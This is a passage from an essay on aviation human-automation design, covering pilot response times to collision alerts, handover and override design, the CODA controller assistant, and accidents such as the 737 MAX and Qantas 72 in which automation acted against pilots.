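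The strict method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. By this measure, pilots had correctly followed 38% of the advisories after 8 seconds and 55% after 12. But this method can count a response as incorrect even when the pilot does everything the designers expect. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when its pilot is told to climb, a 5-second reaction and a 0.25 g pull-up would leave it almost level after 8 seconds. The second method allowed for this by taking into account the vertical speed the aircraft could have reached. By this measure, 55% of responses were correct after 8 seconds and 54% after 12. Another 31% at 8 seconds and 28% at 12 were in the right direction but too weak.

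The methods' results differ most for opposite manoeuvres, which are the most dangerous response. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers, warned that 34% of pilots had manoeuvred in the wrong direction. That figure comes from the strict method, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect overcounts. By the second method, about 5% of responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories were in the wrong direction. Even 5% is a serious problem when the system coordinates two aircraft, because each crew's manoeuvre relies on the other's.

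No more than a third of responses to "climb" and "descend" advisories were correct by either method, even after 16 seconds, so slow reactions cannot be the only problem. About 40% of these pilots moved the right way but too gently. In the earlier example, a pilot who climbs at half the required rate would need the alert about 34 seconds before the aircraft meet, instead of 25, to gain the 350 feet that TCAS seeks at that height. Designers could alert earlier to allow for weak responses, but this would add unnecessary alerts, which might give pilots even less reason to respond firmly. Training and feedback for crews seem a better first remedy.

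Radar cannot measure reaction times precisely. The data came in every 4 seconds and the messages had no timestamp, so an advisory might have begun up to 4 seconds before the recorded time. Delays in estimating vertical speed could also make a pilot's reaction look slower than it was. Michalski and Drozdowski recommend checking the results against data recorded on board.

They also found that pilots responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one. Designers assume pilots will respond to these faster, within 2.5 seconds and at a third of a g, because less time remains. This finding is tentative because EUROCONTROL's count from largely the same data includes only five reversals and two instructions to climb or descend faster.

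The study did not investigate why pilots responded badly. The causes EUROCONTROL lists include pilots misreading the display, misunderstanding the voice message, obeying a controller instead of the alert, and relying on their own view of the traffic. Pilots who think they can see the other aircraft may be looking at the wrong one, or may not know that the other crew is also about to manoeuvre.

Better wording can save some of the time pilots need to understand an alert. An earlier version of TCAS said "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. The message did not specify which way to adjust the speed, and a review of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in which pilots adjusted it the wrong way. The current version says "Level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than necessary, but pilots already know how to do it.

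The current version of TCAS also has a limited remedy for a pilot who does not follow an advisory, added after cases such as the 2002 collision at Überlingen. If two aircraft are both climbing or both descending towards a collision, TCAS can reverse the instruction to the crew who are complying, but only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain. If the first advisory comes 25 seconds before the predicted collision, the window for a reversal is 11 seconds, compared with 1 second if it comes 15 seconds before.

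### Startle and surprise

A pilot who flies 500 short-haul flights a year would receive a resolution advisory about once every six years, so a real one is likely to come as a surprise. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and it can last longer because the person has to work out a new explanation. Startle mainly delays the first action, while surprise also slows understanding and can lead to the wrong decision.

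Surprise may have affected the 747 pilots who noticed the airspeed fault but still followed the false reading, and the captain at Guam, who took about eight seconds to act on the "minimums" call. Neither case isolates the effect of surprise, because the 747 pilots did not also face the same fault with advance notice for comparison, and the crew at Guam had other reasons to be confused. Designers therefore cannot use these cases to work out how many seconds to add to the time budget.

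A traffic advisory should make a resolution advisory less surprising, since its threshold is 10 to 15 seconds longer. But a short-haul pilot who has heard about 200 traffic advisories for each resolution advisory has learned that usually no resolution advisory follows. An airline could counter this by having crews rehearse, each time they hear "Traffic, traffic", what they would do if one did, so that they use the extra time even when they do not expect to need it.

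### Handing over from an AI-based system

A pilot who receives a resolution advisory is usually already supervising the flight and has to make one simple manoeuvre. Someone taking over from an AI-based system may have been doing something else, and has to work out what the system was doing, what has gone wrong and what still works. The 5-second assumption is therefore probably too short for handovers.

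Some of the design advice comes from research on road vehicles. The AAA Foundation's *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (2022) reviewed 96 articles, mostly on simulator or laboratory experiments with cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. It recommends alerts in stages, such as a visual signal followed by a sound, that become more intense as time runs out. Alerts should also indicate the source of danger, and the system should give a reason for the handover. These principles fit aviation's division of alerts into advisories, cautions and warnings. The response times from cars do not apply to aircraft, because a driver can often brake to a stop, while a pilot has to keep flying.

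A landing shows how the stages might work. Suppose a camera-based system is guiding an aircraft towards a runway at 140 knots on a normal 3-degree slope, so the aircraft descends at about 12.4 feet per second. Suppose also that the aircraft must begin to climb away by 200 feet if neither the system nor the pilot can land it safely. The heights in this plan are illustrative.

| Height above the runway | Time until 200 feet | Alert and response |
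| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 feet | 65 seconds | An advisory says that the guidance is becoming less reliable. The pilot looks for the runway and gets ready. |
| 500 feet | 24 seconds | A voice and a display tell the pilot to take over, and a countdown begins. |
| 200 feet | None | If the pilot has not taken over, the aircraft climbs away automatically. |

The automatic climb is a safe default, an action the system takes if nobody responds. It matters because response times vary. If pilots take 12 seconds on average but one in ten takes more than 24, an alert that allows 24 seconds gives twice the average time and still comes too late in a tenth of handovers. Designers should base the alert time on the slower responses in realistic tests and use the default for pilots who take even longer.

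A countdown should end when the default has to begin, not at impact. Otherwise a pilot could use up the time the aircraft needs to climb away. The default also has to work without the part that failed, which in this example means without the camera or the model that interprets its images.

A countdown could help pilots judge whether they have time to investigate, but it could also distract them when they should be looking outside, or rush them into taking over before they understand the problem. Simulator tests should assess whether it helps on balance. A countdown also makes sense only when the system can predict how much time is left. If the aircraft enters unexpected fog at 250 feet, the pilot has about 4 seconds before the climb must begin, which is less than TCAS allows for a much simpler response. In that case the aircraft should start climbing immediately and notify the pilot that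 it is doing so.

Some situations have no safe default. An aircraft with little fuel left cannot keep climbing away, and a sudden climb in busy airspace may create another conflict. If the system then cannot reliably give enough notice, the pilot has to monitor throughout, and the designer cannot rely on a later alert instead.

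## Keeping an override that works

A timely alert is useful only if the person can then change what happens. They might approve an action before the system takes it, veto it within a time window, disconnect the system while it is acting, or correct the result afterwards. These forms of control differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of control | If the person does nothing | What it demands |
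| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | The system does not act | Attention to every proposal |
| Veto | The system acts when the window closes | Attention at a moment the system chooses, and a decision within seconds |
| Disconnection | The system carries on | Continuous monitoring, and readiness to take over the task at once |
| Correction | The effect remains | Noticing the result, with enough time and room left to repair it |

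Approval protects best against inattention, but it takes up the most time. If an assistant proposes 60 routine tasks an hour and a controller needs four seconds to judge each, approving them takes four minutes of every hour. A busy controller will be tempted to approve without reading.

Correction is the weakest form of override, because reversing a command does not reverse its effects. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", the code for a beacon near Bogotá. The flight management computer, which was conventional automation rather than AI, turned the aircraft away from the airport. The crew took almost a minute to realise they were going the wrong way (Olson, 2001, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*). They could still have entered the right beacon, but by then the aircraft was descending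 among mountains, and it crashed into one.

### What pilots prefer and what they miss

Researchers call approval "management by consent" and veto "management by exception". For *Automation management strategies*, Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. This shift is sensible for unimportant tasks, but for important ones it means that pilots would rather let the automation act without their approval when they have the least time to check its actions.

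The survey also found that 78.2% of the pilots had been surprised by automation. Many thought overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. A pilot can have both complaints because one control may be easy to knock by accident while another is hard to work.

Requiring a pilot's consent before the automation acts is an imperfect safeguard. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction had incompatible goals, while in others the automation carried out a sound instruction incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worse when the automation was at fault, and worst when it did more than they expected.

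A runway change shows how this can happen. Olson explains that when a pilot selects a different runway, some flight management computers also delete the altitude limits stored for the descent, since a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to meet those limits. The pilot confirms that the runway has changed but has no reason to look for an unrequested deletion. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

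Distrusting the automation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they had high trust in air traffic control, as one might expect, but also if they had low trust in the automation. A sceptical pilot still has to know what to check, so the most direct remedy is for the approval screen to list everything a proposal would change, with any change the pilot did not request at the top.

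A veto requires the same understanding in less time. It also creates a dilemma about when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using the rules of a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it.

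### Approval and veto in a controller's assistant

CODA, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, has built both forms of control into an assistant for controllers who handle traffic between airports. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Engineers wrote the thresholds that determine how much the assistant does, but the assistant can also use trained models' estimates of the controller's fatigue and workload.

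The CODA assistant has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for the controller to approve. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto. The screen shows the controller's tasks in one column and CODA's in another, and a task moves between the columns when it is reassigned. Each move comes with a short reason, such as high predicted traffic.

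CODA may take on only routine tasks that the controller can interrupt and reverse. Whether an action qualifies can depend on its purpose. A speed change that smooths the flow of traffic may be eligible, but one that keeps two aircraft apart stays with the controller. CODA also does not act on any flight involved in a suspected conflict.

To choose a mode, the software rates traffic, pending tasks and the controller's need for support as low, medium or high, now and in the near future. It combines the present and predicted rating for each into a score and compares the highest score with a threshold. The score has to stay above the threshold for a set time before the mode changes, and the threshold for stepping back down is lower, so that the assistant does not switch back and forth between modes. If the estimate of the controller's state is missing or unreliable, the assistant cannot enter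 Proactive-Strong.

The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto. Two experienced controllers who reviewed it in October 2024 called this "much too short" and said "10 is better, 15 even better". Two opinions are thin evidence for any particular number, but a simple calculation also favors a longer window. Suppose a controller glances at the assistant every 12 seconds and needs three seconds to read a notice and reject it. With a five-second window, the controller has to glance within the first two seconds, which happens about 17% of the time. A ten-second window leaves enough time in 58% of cases, and a 15-second window always does. A sound would help, except when the controller is talking to a pilot.

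The controllers also suggested being able to take a task back at any time until CODA had started it. This seems better than any fixed time limit, because they could veto a task for as long as doing so was harmless. They wanted a symbol beside any value CODA had changed, which would help them correct a mistake they had not vetoed.

Proactive-Strong relies on the controller's veto, but it tends to switch on when the controller is busiest and least able to use one. Restricting it to routine, reversible tasks makes this tolerable, but it would be much harder to defend for tasks that keep aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues present CODA as a design study and do not report whether it improves controllers' performance, so the study does not prove that vetoes work.

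### What makes an override usable

An override is usable only if the person knows when it is needed, can reach it, and can use it without a long procedure. It must also have enough authority and strength to prevail over the automation, stop the right function, and leave the person with an aircraft they can fly.

The rules for autopilots cover all six. The American rule is section 25.1329, which eCFR's *Flight guidance system* sets out in full, and the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) gives guidance on meeting it. EASA proposed a corresponding European rule, CS 25.1329, in 2006. Nearly all the autopilots and autothrust systems under these rules are conventional, but the tests would be the same for an AI-based system that flew the aircraft.

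| Test | What the American rule or guidance asks for |
| --- | --- |
| The pilot knows it is needed | A display of the current mode and any change of mode; the position of a switch is not enough |
| The pilot can reach it | A disconnect button on each control wheel, which the pilot can find without looking and press without shifting grip |
| It needs no long procedure | A quick disconnect with minimal hand movement; pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable backup |
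| It has enough authority and strength | No hazard when a pilot pushes or pulls against the autopilot |
| It stops the right function | Separate controls for autopilot and autothrust, and an assessment of what happens if either fails to disconnect |
| The aircraft is flyable afterwards | Only a minor disturbance in normal conditions; even in rare ones, no need for exceptional skill, alertness or strength |

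Accidents show why an override's strength needs its own test. In April 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot trimmed the nose up to climb away while the pilots pushed the nose down to land. Trim adjusts the tail so the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the controls, and it can be powerful. Pushing against that A300's autopilot did not disconnect it. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A disconnect control was available, but according to Olson the pilots did not realize they needed it.

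The FAA now advises that an autopilot should disconnect when a pilot applies a significant force, 25 pounds on some aircraft. Below that force, the automatic trim should not run against the pilot. Older autopilots can still stay on and trim against the pilot. In December 2014, lightning struck a Saab 2000 near the Shetland Islands, and the captain pulled back on the controls without realising that the autopilot was still on and trimming the nose down. The crew recovered about 1,100 feet above the sea. The *G-LGNO Safety Recommendation Document* records that British investigators then called for a review of autopilots that could create the same hazard. EASA issued a directive for the Saab 2000 and amended its guidance on CS 25.1329.

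An override can also work as intended and still leave the pilot in trouble. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine off San Francisco. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more control to keep the wings level, but the crew could not easily see how much it was applying. When they disconnected it, the force they needed surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered. The FAA's guidance, under the heading "bark before bite", calls for an alert before a situation reaches this point.

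Olson cites a study in which more than 75% of the problems that pilots reported with overriding automation concerned reprogramming it rather than taking manual control. This matters for AI-based systems that plan or advise, because a pilot will often want to change one part of a plan and keep the rest, and a button that only turns the system off does not help with that.

EASA's nearest equivalent for AI-based systems is objective HF-04 in its 2024 concept paper. If procedures require someone to validate a decision, the system should be able to ask the end user for a cross-check. EASA takes the idea from the practice of having a second person check certain actions, which reduces errors and keeps that person aware of the situation. At Level 2A, where the system acts under the user's direction, its feedback should come early enough for the user to double-check or veto any decision or action.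 The time allowed should reflect how much the user has to read and how critical the action is. The system should also choose a suitable channel, such as a visual message when the user is listening to the radio.

HF-04 is right about what the time should depend on, but it gives no method for calculating it and sets no test of whether users can veto a bad decision. A manufacturer could offer CODA's original five seconds and argue that it complied. The autopilot guidance is more concrete, although its figures are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Under section 25.1329, an autopilot failure must not create a hazard if the pilot starts to correct it within a "reasonable period of time", and the FAA translates this into seconds for testing. The pilot normally takes at least one second to recognise a failure, then another three seconds to react in a climb, cruise or descent, or one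 second during an approach or a manoeuvre.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*). On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX 8 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both accidents, a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

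MCAS was conventional software that Boeing added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s when its wings met the air at a steep angle. It operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. If a sensor reported too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that MCAS relied on a single, faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight, and that Boeing had not told pilots about the function.

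The pilots had three ways to resist MCAS. The most natural was to pull back on the control column. But the column moves the elevators, which are smaller than the stabiliser and can't counteract it if it moves far enough. On earlier 737s, pulling back also interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled this feature for MCAS. *Lion Air Flight 610*, a short account of the accident, reports that the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force near the end. Certification rules allow for only 75 pounds in a brief two-handed pull.

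The pilots could also use the trim switches on the control wheel. These stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time, so if a pilot restored only 1.5 degrees, the aircraft would be one degree further out of trim after every cycle. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived.

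Finally, two cut-out switches between the pilots disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. On the same Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same problem, used these switches and landed safely. But KNKT found that their defect report was incomplete, so engineers did not fix the fault, and the next crew had to find the solution for themselves.

The pilots had little evidence that the stabiliser was the problem. The standard checklist for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, whereas MCAS kept stopping and starting. The false reading could also set off several other alerts at once, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. These included a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed or altitude. None of these alerts pointed to the stabiliser. The override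 was within reach, but it failed the test of whether the pilot knows it is needed.

The Ethiopian crew had more information, because Boeing and the FAA had told pilots after the Lion Air accident to use the cut-out switches. The first officer called for them about 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. The switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to raise the nose, so the crew could trim only by turning a wheel by hand. The aircraft was flying very fast, with its engines still at take-off thrust, and the stabiliser was well out of position. The resulting load made the wheel too hard to turn. Flight data indicate that the crew then switched the electric trim back on. MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground.

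The NTSB argued, perhaps rightly, that this crew could have recovered by making better use of the electric trim before cutting it out, and by reducing thrust. But an override should not need a long procedure, and this one would have required several steps in the right order while the column shook and the aircraft accelerated. It also failed to leave the crew with an aircraft they could fly.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem at once and correct it without exceptional skill or strength. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that the company had relied on a response within four seconds, the same total that the FAA's autopilot guidance gives for a climb. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so it moved about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and had completed the full 2.5 degrees after ten. The committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots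 had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's tests of pilot response also left out the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

Section 25.1329 did not cover MCAS, which was not part of the autopilot, and pressing the autopilot's disconnect button would not have stopped it. This is a good reason to apply the six tests to every function that can move the aircraft, whatever it is called. Boeing's later redesign addressed several of these tests. MCAS now activates only when both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and cannot command more than a pilot can counter with the column.

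The lesson also applies to machine learning, because the accidents did not depend on how engineers had built the software. MCAS worked as designed on the data it received. The mistake was to count pilots as a safeguard without checking what they would see and feel. A learned system could be worse, because it could go wrong while every sensor was working, leaving the crew no faulty part to find. More broadly, the FAA noted in 2025 that traditional methods of assessing failures do not consider the range of pilots' behaviour.

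### Less visible ways an override fails

Like many overrides, the cut-out switches removed something useful along with the faulty function. A pilot who disconnects an autopilot because it is following a bad route has to fly by hand while working out a better one. Sometimes flying by hand is impossible. Olson gives the example of an automatic landing in very poor visibility, which requires more precision than a human pilot can achieve. People may put up with a fault for too long if they know that overriding it means losing a great deal. Designers can reduce this loss by letting people reject one output, or switch off one function, while keeping the rest. CODA's controllers, for instance, can take back a single task.

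People may also be reluctant to use an override that works. Suppose an airline's AI system recommends fast routes and the company measures how often captains decline them. The captains are free to decline, but each refusal counts against them. A controller may likewise hesitate to reject a recommendation if doing so slows traffic, and a first officer may hesitate to contradict both the software and the captain. Research on cockpit overrides has concentrated on displays and controls, so it is hard to say how common this reluctance is. An employer can at least record overrides to find faults in the system, and keep those records out of staff appraisals.

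Another obstacle to overriding the system is having no alternative plan. A controller can reject a proposed landing order in a second, but then needs another order for the same dozen aircraft as they get closer. If the controller has not been following the traffic, accepting a doubtful plan may be the safest choice left. EASA partly addresses this in objective HF-05, under which a system that detects a poor strategy in a complex situation should offer a better one, and should be able to act on the user's rejection. A system that only repeats its proposal would fail this objective. Keeping a simple fallback ready, such as holding the aircraft where they are, would help more, because the controller could then reject the system's plan before having a complete replacement.

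### When the person is wrong

One objection to easy overrides is that people also override systems that are right. Controllers in the experiment by Westin, Borst and Hilburn rejected some of their own earlier solutions when these appeared to come from a machine. In a later thesis, Westin (2017) suggests that people may come to distrust a system because they cannot see its reasoning or because that reasoning differs from their own. Pilots also sometimes manoeuvre against a collision avoidance instruction.

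The objection becomes stronger as systems improve. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and its user rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The user catches eight errors and makes about 50 needless rejections, or six for each error caught. If engineers reduce the errors to one in 1,000 and the user behaves as before, the user makes about 62 needless rejections for each error caught. Whether the override is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rejecting a good shortcut wastes some fuel, while accepting a route into a mountain kills everyone on board, so the override could be worthwhile even at 62 to one. It would not be if the needless rejections were themselves dangerous, as when a pilot ignores an instruction to avoid another aircraft.

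Designers can therefore do a lot to limit the harm from a mistaken override. The aircraft should stay in a safe state afterwards, and the person should be able to turn the system back on easily. The display can also show the consequences of rejecting a proposal, such as extra fuel use or the next conflict. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study missed problems largely because they could not tell what the automation was going to do, and better information of this kind would help people recognise good proposals as well as bad ones.

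An override can be made harder to use where accidental use would be more dangerous. The FAA's guidance applies this principle to autopilots. Bumping the column while getting into the seat should not disconnect the autopilot, and on some aircraft the FAA has accepted a higher disconnection force near the ground, where an accidental disconnection would be more serious. The extra effort must still be small enough for a pilot to manage in an emergency. A confirmation screen may be reasonable before a controller discards an hour's planning, but a pilot should not have to go through one to override the automation when the aircraft is diving.

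## When automation acts against the human's commands

Some aircraft systems can overrule the pilot. This can be justified because some hazards leave no time for a human response, and a pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or unaware of the danger. However, the system may be acting on bad data and could replace a sound command with a dangerous one.

Whether the pilot or the system should prevail depends on how often each is wrong when they disagree. Suppose each must choose between climbing and descending, and the pilot chooses wrongly in one case in 100 and the system in one case in 1,000, independently. When they disagree, the pilot is wrong about 91% of the time. But if a faulty sensor raises the system's error rate to one in 20, the pilot is wrong in only about 16% of disagreements. To justify giving a system final authority, it therefore needs both a good average record and the ability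 to recognise when its data are faulty.

### Hard limits and limits that force can exceed

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within the speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. This conventional automation is most extensive on fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers interpret the pilot's control movements. Airbus generally uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed with any amount of force on the controls. On the 777 and 787, Boeing uses limits that add resistance to the controls but that the pilot can override with enough force.

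| Danger | Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft | Boeing 777 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steep bank | The pilot cannot bank beyond 67 degrees | Beyond 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank |
| Stall | With the stick fully back, the aircraft stays just short of a stall | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can keep pulling |
| Overloading the structure | The pilot cannot exceed 2.5 g with the flaps up | No hard limit |

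The Airbus design lets a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain pull the stick all the way back and get close to the aircraft's best possible climb. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and a startled pilot may pull too little or stall.

Boeing reasons that designers cannot foresee every situation, so the pilot should have the final say, with the rising force as a warning. Certification rules also require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. An aircraft designed for 2.5 g should therefore survive 3.75 g, but a hard limit prevents the pilot from using that margin. The crew of the China Airlines 747 that dived off San Francisco pulled about 5 g as they recovered, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. However, a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive. Accident rates can't easily show which approach is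 safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

A hard limit resembles, on a small scale, what the FAA calls autonomous automation, so it has to work in all conditions. Airbus addresses this partly by having the flight computers remove some limits when they detect unreliable data, as happened on Air France 447. The crew then lose that protection when they may need it most, but keeping the limits would mean basing them on false readings.

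### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its computers failed to recognise false readings. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to the computers' method of checking for such readings, which nearly always worked.

The A330 had three units that supplied the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. The flight control computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed sharply from the other values, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out single spikes. But if a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the computers could accept it as real.

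One unit began sending spikes of this kind without marking them as invalid. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received a stream of warnings, most of them false. Two minutes later, the computers responded to an apparently dangerous angle by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, before the crew landed at Learmonth.

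A limit that pilots could override by force would probably have made little difference, because passengers would have hit the ceiling before a pilot could override it. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, acted repeatedly, so the crew's means of resisting it mattered much more. Protection against a brief, violent command has to come from checking the data and limiting how forcefully the system can act.

The ATSB classed the flaw's effect as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic, and found its rate acceptable under the certification rules. Those rules allow such an effect about once in 10 million flight hours, and this was the only known case in over 28 million. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, 28 million hours would produce one case or none about 23% of the time.

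Peer reviews, a safety assessment and testing had all missed the flaw. Once investigators found it, Airbus could redesign the rule that caused it. If a trained model had produced the false angle, there might have been no single rule to correct.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, also conventional automation, takes control when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an account by one of the system's developers, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Pilots can become disoriented, concentrate too hard on a target, or lose consciousness under high g-forces, which leaves them unable to respond to a warning.

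The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version of the system, describes its two main parts. A monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of terrain heights. If a collision is imminent, a controller rolls the wings level and pulls up. On the F-16 the pull-up is 5 g, and the system returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

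The system can wait longer before acting if it pulls up hard. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses about 380 feet of height every second. Not counting the height lost while the aircraft rolls level and builds up the pull, a 5 g recovery uses about 590 feet and a 2 g recovery about 2,250 feet, so the 5 g recovery can start more than four seconds later. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to come 1,900 feet higher than the automatic recovery, when a pilot who was diving on purpose might not yet intend to pull up.

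Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limit of earlier warning systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. To find out how late Auto GCAS had to act to avoid being a nuisance, engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own comfort threshold. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, call the result a "nuisance budget", which is the time between when pilots would no longer consider a recovery a nuisance and when the strongest recovery would just clear the ground.

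Waiting also makes the system unlikely to overrule a deliberate choice, because a conscious pilot who knows where the ground is would normally have pulled up by then.

The designers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Because avoiding collisions comes last, the system does nothing unless it can establish that acting would help. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a "recovery" based on a false attitude reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. This leaves a disoriented pilot with a failed sensor unprotected.

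Pilots can override Auto GCAS during a recovery or turn it off. Two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so the recovery should not surprise the pilot. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, but also because it flew the manoeuvre they would have flown themselves. However, test pilots who had watched the system work are not typical users. The researchers also warn that other pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, or take more risks because they expect the system to save them.

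Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. These figures come from the system's developers and supporters, but many of the cases are hard to dispute. In one, a student fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre and woke as the aircraft was recovering.

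The record of unnecessary activations is much less clear, because none of these accounts gives the number in service. The best public figures come from a civil experiment. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report few nuisances in 53 flights of a light aircraft fitted with NASA's version. But the flights totaled only 61.3 hours and exposed critical deficiencies in the software. Light aircraft cannot climb as well as fighters, so civil designs add climbing turns to the left and right as escape maneuvers. According to the same report, the pilot must be able to disconnect the system immediately in case it activates by mistake.

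### Emergency automatic landing

Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds, whereas Garmin's Emergency Autoland can fly the rest of the trip. Autoland is used in small aircraft, often with one pilot, whose passengers may not know how to land. Regulators say it uses a navigation database, satellite positioning and a radio altimeter, and they don't mention a trained model.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a British safety notice, lists one manual and three automatic triggers for Autoland. AOPA's *Hands Off* and King Air Magazine describe some of the steps before it activates.

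| Trigger | What happens before the landing sequence begins |
| --- | --- |
| Somebody presses the Autoland button | A delay of up to 10 seconds, depending on the aircraft |
| The pilot seems inactive | After 20 minutes without a button press, a message appears; it turns amber with a chime a minute later, then red after another 30 seconds |
| The cabin loses pressure | The autopilot descends, by default to 15,000 feet |
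| The pilot keeps flying outside safe limits | The system nudges the controls, then levels the aircraft |

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot key on the panel. A passenger could press either by accident, so after a cancellation the screen shows how to restart Autoland.

Once active, the system sets the emergency transponder code and broadcasts a mayday call. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it then pauses for 25 seconds so controllers can move other traffic. Its next message gives the chosen airport, the runway and the time to landing, and includes the words "pilot incapacitation". The system cannot detect other aircraft or follow a controller's instructions, and it will not abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway, so everyone else must keep clear.

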